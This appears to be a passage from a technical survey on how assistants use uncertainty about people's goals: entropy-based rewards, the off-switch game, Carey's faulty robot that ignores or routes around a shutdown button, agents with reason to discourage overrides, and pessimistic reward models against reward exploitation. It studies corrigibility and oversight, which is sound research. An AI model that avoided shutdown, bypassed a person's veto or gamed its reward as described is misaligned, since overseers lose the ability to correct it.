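Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, trained an assistant to recommend films in conversation, using the model's own uncertainty to compute the reward. Before and after each exchange, a program samples five lists of five films from the model and measures the entropy of the recommended titles, giving more weight to those near the top of each list. The reward is the fall in entropy, so training doesn't require knowing which film the user wants. But a model can get the same reward by becoming more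 certain about the wrong films.

| Training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model | Right film found, INSPIRED data | Right film found, ReDial data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 25.4% |
| Reward that uses the right film and another model's rating of the conversation | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Fall in entropy after each exchange | 27.9% | 31.6% |

The assistant also needed fewer turns, 3.07 instead of 3.37 on INSPIRED and 2.75 instead of 2.94 on ReDial. The reward was useful, although the users were simulated and the advantage over the reward that uses the right film was small, especially on INSPIRED. Bai and colleagues did not test whether lower entropy came with better accuracy for individual users. They scored a fixed set of conversations, which limits how far the model can raise its reward by becoming overconfident. The risk of overconfidence would be greater if training kept generating new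 conversations and scoring them with the changing model.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, did train on new conversations. Their system, ASIG, samples hypotheses from the model being trained, removes those that contradict earlier answers, and calculates the EIG of the model's next question from the replies the model predicts. It more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Twenty Questions, but a 14-billion-parameter one gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

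Because expected information gain (EIG) doesn't show when to stop asking questions, Hartmann and colleagues added a reward for guessing correctly and a penalty for each extra turn. The model rarely made a specific guess early in training, so they first trained it without the EIG reward.

Kriz and colleagues instead calculated the EIG with a belief from outside the network being trained. It gives equal probability to 200 animals, and GPT-5 estimates how likely each answer is for each animal. Their small Gemma model solved more games than ASIG on animals, plants and countries, and about as many on celebrities. It took 39 seconds per game, compared with about 40 minutes for BED-LLM. The outside belief probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because their model also learned to reason before asking, while ASIG learned to produce the question directly.

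They also tested a version trained on medical games, using simulated patients. The model asked five questions, and then GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the conversation. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin conditions absent from training and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties. Each group had fewer than 100 cases, so the standard errors are about 3 points and the gains are uncertain. Because the number of questions was fixed, the test also didn't measure how well the model could decide when to stop asking.

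## Is it good enough for deferring to the person and acting cautiously?

An assistant that has chosen an action can still let the person stop it. Its reason for doing so comes from the same probabilities it uses to decide when to ask.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot would let a person switch it off. Their argument has six premises:

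- The robot has one action in mind, worth $U$ to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait.
- The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, so both receive the same payoff.
- The robot does not know $U$ and has only a belief about it.
- The person knows $U$, allows the action if $U$ is positive, and otherwise switches the robot off.
- Waiting costs nothing.
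- The person's decision is the robot's only further source of information about $U$.

If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead and earns $U$, and the person stops a bad one, which earns 0. Waiting therefore earns $\max(U,0)$ in every case. Without waiting, the robot must rely on its belief, and the better of acting and switching itself off earns $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$ on average. The value of the veto is the difference:

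$$V=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Since $\max(U,0)$ is always at least $U$ and at least 0, its average is at least $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and at least 0, so $V$ is never negative. $V$ shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the assistant proposes to help the walker reach A, which earns 10 points if the walker's goal is A and loses 10 points if it is B.

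| Belief in A | Act now | Propose and wait | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The veto is worth half as much as the answer to "A or B?", because a vetoed assistant stops instead of helping with the other goal. If consulting the person costs 1 point, the assistant with the exact posterior of 0.80 defers and earns 7 points on average. The overconfident assistant estimates that acting will earn 9.4 points, so it acts and earns 6 on average.

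If consulting the person had no downside, even the overconfident assistant would wait, because 0.3 is more than 0. Some doubt is enough to justify deferring as long as the veto has no downside and the person never errs. Otherwise the amount of doubt matters, and whether the assistant defers when it should depends on how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

### When the person can make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Suppose that the person judges a proposal wrongly with probability $\epsilon$, whether it is good or bad. With a belief $p$ in A, waiting earns $10(p-\epsilon)$ and acting earns $20p-10$, so waiting is better when

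$$\epsilon<1-p$$

The assistant should defer when the person is less likely than the assistant to be wrong. With the exact posterior, it defers to anyone who errs less than 20% of the time. With an overconfident belief of 0.97, it defers only to people who err less than 3% of the time. If a person errs 10% of the time, waiting earns 7 points and acting earns 6, but the overconfident assistant would act without asking, even though consulting the person carries no penalty.

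Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error. Waiting is better than acting when the harm the person is expected to prevent exceeds the benefit they are expected to block by mistake. A robot with an overconfident belief underestimates that harm and overestimates that benefit.

The width of a belief can matter more than its mean. For a Gaussian belief with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a rational person's veto is worth

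$$V=\sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)-|\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma)$$

where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi$ the probability below a given value. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 8, the veto is worth 1.05. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to 0.12, and halving it again to 0.001. A network whose mean is right but whose width is too small by a factor of two would undervalue the person's veto about ninefold.

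Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of each customer's preference. Customers gained most when the width of the robot's belief matched that of the true posterior. A wider belief made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

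### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

Even if the assistant's beliefs are calibrated and the person is rational, deferring may not be the best choice when the person lacks information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which one the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

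| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to refuse the code on the old system and allow it on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs the old-system code without asking and waits only with the new-system code, the average is 1.75. The best policy here sometimes bypasses the person, even though nobody is irrational or miscalibrated.

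Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always deferring if it observes nothing relevant that the person doesn't already know. Otherwise, giving the person more information or the assistant less can make the best policy less deferential. An assistant that infers goals from behaviour may be close to the case where deferring loses nothing, since people usually know their own goals, but it may know more than they do about the consequences of an action.

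### A belief that leaves out the truth

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot needs a shutdown button most when its designers have made a mistake, and the same mistake can remove its reason to obey. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a robot learns a person's reward function while helping them.)

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the robot calculate the risky option's value as $2+52\theta$. If $\theta$ is 1, the faulty robot takes the risky option and loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, but it makes the average outcome negative no matter how well the person gives orders.

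A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are positive, so it assigns no value to the veto. Its probabilities for $\theta$ are correct, but it assigns zero probability to its reward function being wrong. An observer network can likewise assign zero probability to a goal that its simulator never generated.

Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to shut down on command. The person orders the safe option and shuts the robot down if it disobeys. In nine cases out of ten this earns 1, and in the other it earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route where the person has no chance to press the button, it does, and the loss returns. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have earned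 works if avoiding the button is slightly worse for the robot, but fails if avoiding it is slightly better.

Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module whose code they can verify, and for a robot with no incentive to remove that module. Verifying a few lines of code is more realistic than verifying an entire prior and human model, but Carey does not solve the incentive problem.

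### Obeying or inferring

The opposite objection is that an assistant can defer too much. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes gives the wrong one. They proved that, if its model is right, a robot that infers the person's preferences from the orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if they behave identically, which happens when the person is perfectly rational.

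Suppose the walker takes two steps towards A and then tells the assistant to help with B. If people give the right order two-thirds of the time, the exact posterior for A is still 0.67, and the assistant does better to disobey. If they give the right order nine times in ten, the exact posterior for A falls to 0.31, and the assistant should obey. In that second case, an assistant that gave A a probability of 0.97 before the order would still give it 0.78 afterwards, so it would disobey and be wrong 69% of the time.

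The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct, but Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with incorrect models. A robot whose model lacked features that the person cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still outperformed the blindly obedient one. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

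They also propose a check in which the robot obeys the first few orders, ten in their experiment, and calculates how often its own estimate after a single order would have led to the same action. With the right features, this should happen nearly every time, so a low rate suggests that features are missing and that the robot should keep obeying. The check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when none were. Carey points out that it can miss other errors. For example, a robot that can't tell two actions apart would calculate that it predicts the person perfectly while always carrying out the worse one.

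The check uses the single reward estimate that best explains the orders. A robot with this estimate acts the same way whatever it assumes about the person's reliability, unlike a robot that uses the full posterior. But a single estimate doesn't represent uncertainty, so an assistant can't use it to calculate the value of a veto.

### Deference that does not depend on the belief

Some researchers prefer to build deference into the agent's objectives rather than derive it from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all the usual criteria for accepting correction across a broad class of problems. It proposes several reward functions in a strict order, with safety first, so that no gain on the task can outweigh obeying a shutdown command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and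 Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that if an agent regards its goal as settled and sees no chance that people will correct a mistake, the power to override it is only a risk to that goal. Even an agent whose goal is human welfare, and which has no reason to harm people, could still have a reason to make them less likely to use the override. Clark accepts that an uncertain agent would prefer to defer if its uncertainty is calibrated and people are rational enough. But an overconfident network that gives one goal a probability of 1 would lead an assistant to treat that goal as settled when it should still be uncertain.

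The argument is theoretical, and Clark notes that researchers disagree about how common such agents are. It is also difficult to design an agent that doesn't care whether the button is pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which assumes that an agent cares about the results of its actions but not about tampering with the button itself. Such an agent will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

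A fixed rule to stop when told protects people if the assistant's belief about their goals is wrong, but it also lets a toddler switch the assistant off. The rule helps only if someone notices a problem and gives the command. When no one has noticed, the assistant must either ask every time or use its belief to decide when to ask, perhaps with a threshold set by conformal prediction. An engineer can combine the two by using a fixed rule for stop commands and a calibrated belief for deciding when to ask.

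### Acting cautiously

An assistant that can't consult anyone can still avoid actions that would be disastrous if it is wrong about the goal. One way is to choose the action with the highest average reward in the worst 10% of cases under its belief. Another is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each action's expected reward.

With a belief of 0.80 in A, helping with A loses 10 points in all of the worst 10% of cases, so a cautious assistant does nothing. With a belief of 0.97, the worst 10% of cases are about 30% losses and 70% gains, averaging about +4, so the same assistant helps. Caution doesn't protect against an overconfident belief because the assistant uses that belief to calculate the risk.

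Rules for deferring to the person and acting cautiously depend on the unlikely outcomes in the tails of the belief. Suppose an action's reward is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, except for a 3% chance of serious harm, with a reward of −20. Suppose also that a network reports the Gaussian part correctly but misses the harm.

| | Network's belief | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1.0 | 0.4 |
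| Average of the worst 10% | −0.8 | −6.6 |
| Truth inside the network's 90% region | 90% expected | 87% actual |

With 200 test cases, the tester would expect the true reward to fall outside the region in 20 and would find about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Coverage measures how often the true reward falls outside the region, but not how far. A direct test of the tail is more sensitive. The true reward should fall below the network's 1% point in 2 of the 200 cases, and here it would do so in about 8.

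Training also does little to make the tails accurate. The ELBO barely penalises a network for leaving out an unlikely goal, and training with the log score includes few examples of such goals. In small grid worlds, for example, QVIRL's 90% regions had almost exactly the right coverage, but its risk-averse policy barely improved the worst cases. In larger worlds, QVIRL's belief is trained only at the states in its data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states that the expert did not visit, where uncertainty is most useful.

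### Pessimistic reward models

Most evidence on caution comes from language models. Developers train a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, and the training tends to find responses whose scores are too high. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is about 2.5 too high on average. Pessimism lowers a response's score if the reward model's estimate is uncertain.

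Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common pessimistic rules are versions of one formula. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training just described.) Imagine an adversary who may replace the belief $p(r)$ about a reward with a worse one, $Q$, but pays for moving away from $p$. The resulting cautious reward is

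$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

When $\tau$ is very large, the adversary changes almost nothing, so $\tilde r$ is close to the average reward. As $\tau$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the worst reward that the belief allows. For a Gaussian belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r = \mu - \sigma^2/(2\tau)$. The table applies this formula to the offer of help with A.

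| Rule | Belief in A of 0.80 | Belief in A of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Cautious reward, $\tau=10$ | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Cautious reward, $\tau=5$ | −2.3 | 5.2 |
| Worst reward | −10 | −10 |

At $\tau=5$, the exact assistant does nothing and the overconfident one acts. The worst-reward rule ignores the probabilities, so the overconfidence does no harm, but an assistant that follows it would never help anyone unless it was certain of their goal. The Gaussian version can be too pessimistic when the belief isn't Gaussian. With $\tau=1$ and a belief of 0.80, it gives −26, although the worst possible outcome is −10.

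Hahami and colleagues also show that if reward is instead treated as evidence that a response is optimal, the same formula results with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises a response's score. Pessimism is therefore a choice about robustness and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

The paper reviews earlier experiments but contains none of its own. Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that penalising disagreement among several reward models, or using the lowest of their scores, reduced the exploitation of errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but that their members could share faults. For example, if every reward model overrates long answers, the lowest score for a long answer will also be too high. They also found that using the lowest score could do worse than using the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

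Small ensembles also give poor estimates of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71%. In the example with the 3% risk of harm, five samples from the belief would all miss the harm 86% of the time.

The scoring system of Qiao and colleagues, which estimates how likely a partial solution is to succeed, applies pessimism to an amortized belief. It multiplies the weight of each reward head by $e^{-r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the head's estimate. The adversary in the formula above would change the belief in the same way. This is meant to correct a known bias in the estimates, which are too high for the weaker model that uses them because the training labels came from a strong language model.

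The correction has little effect if the belief is already too concentrated. Suppose two heads estimate success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, and $\tau$ is 0.1. If the heads have equal weight, the correction lowers the combined estimate from 0.55 to 0.53. If the belief gives the head with the higher estimate a weight of 0.99, the combined estimate stays at about 0.60.

### Testing a belief by its decisions

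For these uses, a tester should measure what the assistant loses by relying on the belief. The tester simulates people with known goals, lets the assistant choose between acting, consulting and doing nothing, and adds up the points. The table shows the results for the 900 walkers, each observed for two steps. Acting gains or loses 10 points, and consulting loses 1.

| Network's reports when both steps agree | Calibration error (ECE) | Information gain (nats) | Average points |
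|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, 0.80 | 0 | 0.11 | 5.7 |
| Underconfident, 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 5.7 |
| Overconfident, 0.97 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 5.1 |
| Always 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The underconfident network has the largest calibration error but scores as well as the exact posterior, because it leads to the same decisions. The overconfident network earns more points than one that ignores behaviour, because its best guess is useful. The ranking also depends on the stakes. If the penalty for consulting were 0.2 points, the overconfident assistant would also consult and would match the exact posterior's score, so a tester has to try the range of penalties that the assistant will face.

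Tests of caution should score decisions against the exact posterior where possible, because a reckless action can turn out well under the one true reward in a simulation. In the grid worlds of Bajgar and colleagues, the policy that was optimal for the true reward averaged −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases under the reference posterior, compared with 62.1 for the risk-averse policy based on that posterior. The optimal policy was not chosen to avoid squares about which the demonstrations gave little information.

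Engineers can also build the decision into training. Loss-calibrated inference chooses the belief that leads to decisions with the lowest loss, among those the network can express, rather than the one with the smallest KL divergence. Amortized Bayesian decision making trains a network to use the person's behaviour to predict the loss of each action, without first inferring a belief. If training minimises the squared error over simulated people, the best prediction is the average loss under the exact posterior. But the network learns the losses used in training, so if the stakes differ between people, engineers must give them to the network as an input or retrain it.

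A decision test on simulated people still assumes the human model is correct. If real walkers step towards their goal with probability 0.6 instead of the model's 2/3, the assistant acts after five steps towards A when it should consult, yet the simulated test gives it a perfect score. At these stakes, the mistake loses only 0.16 points per walker.
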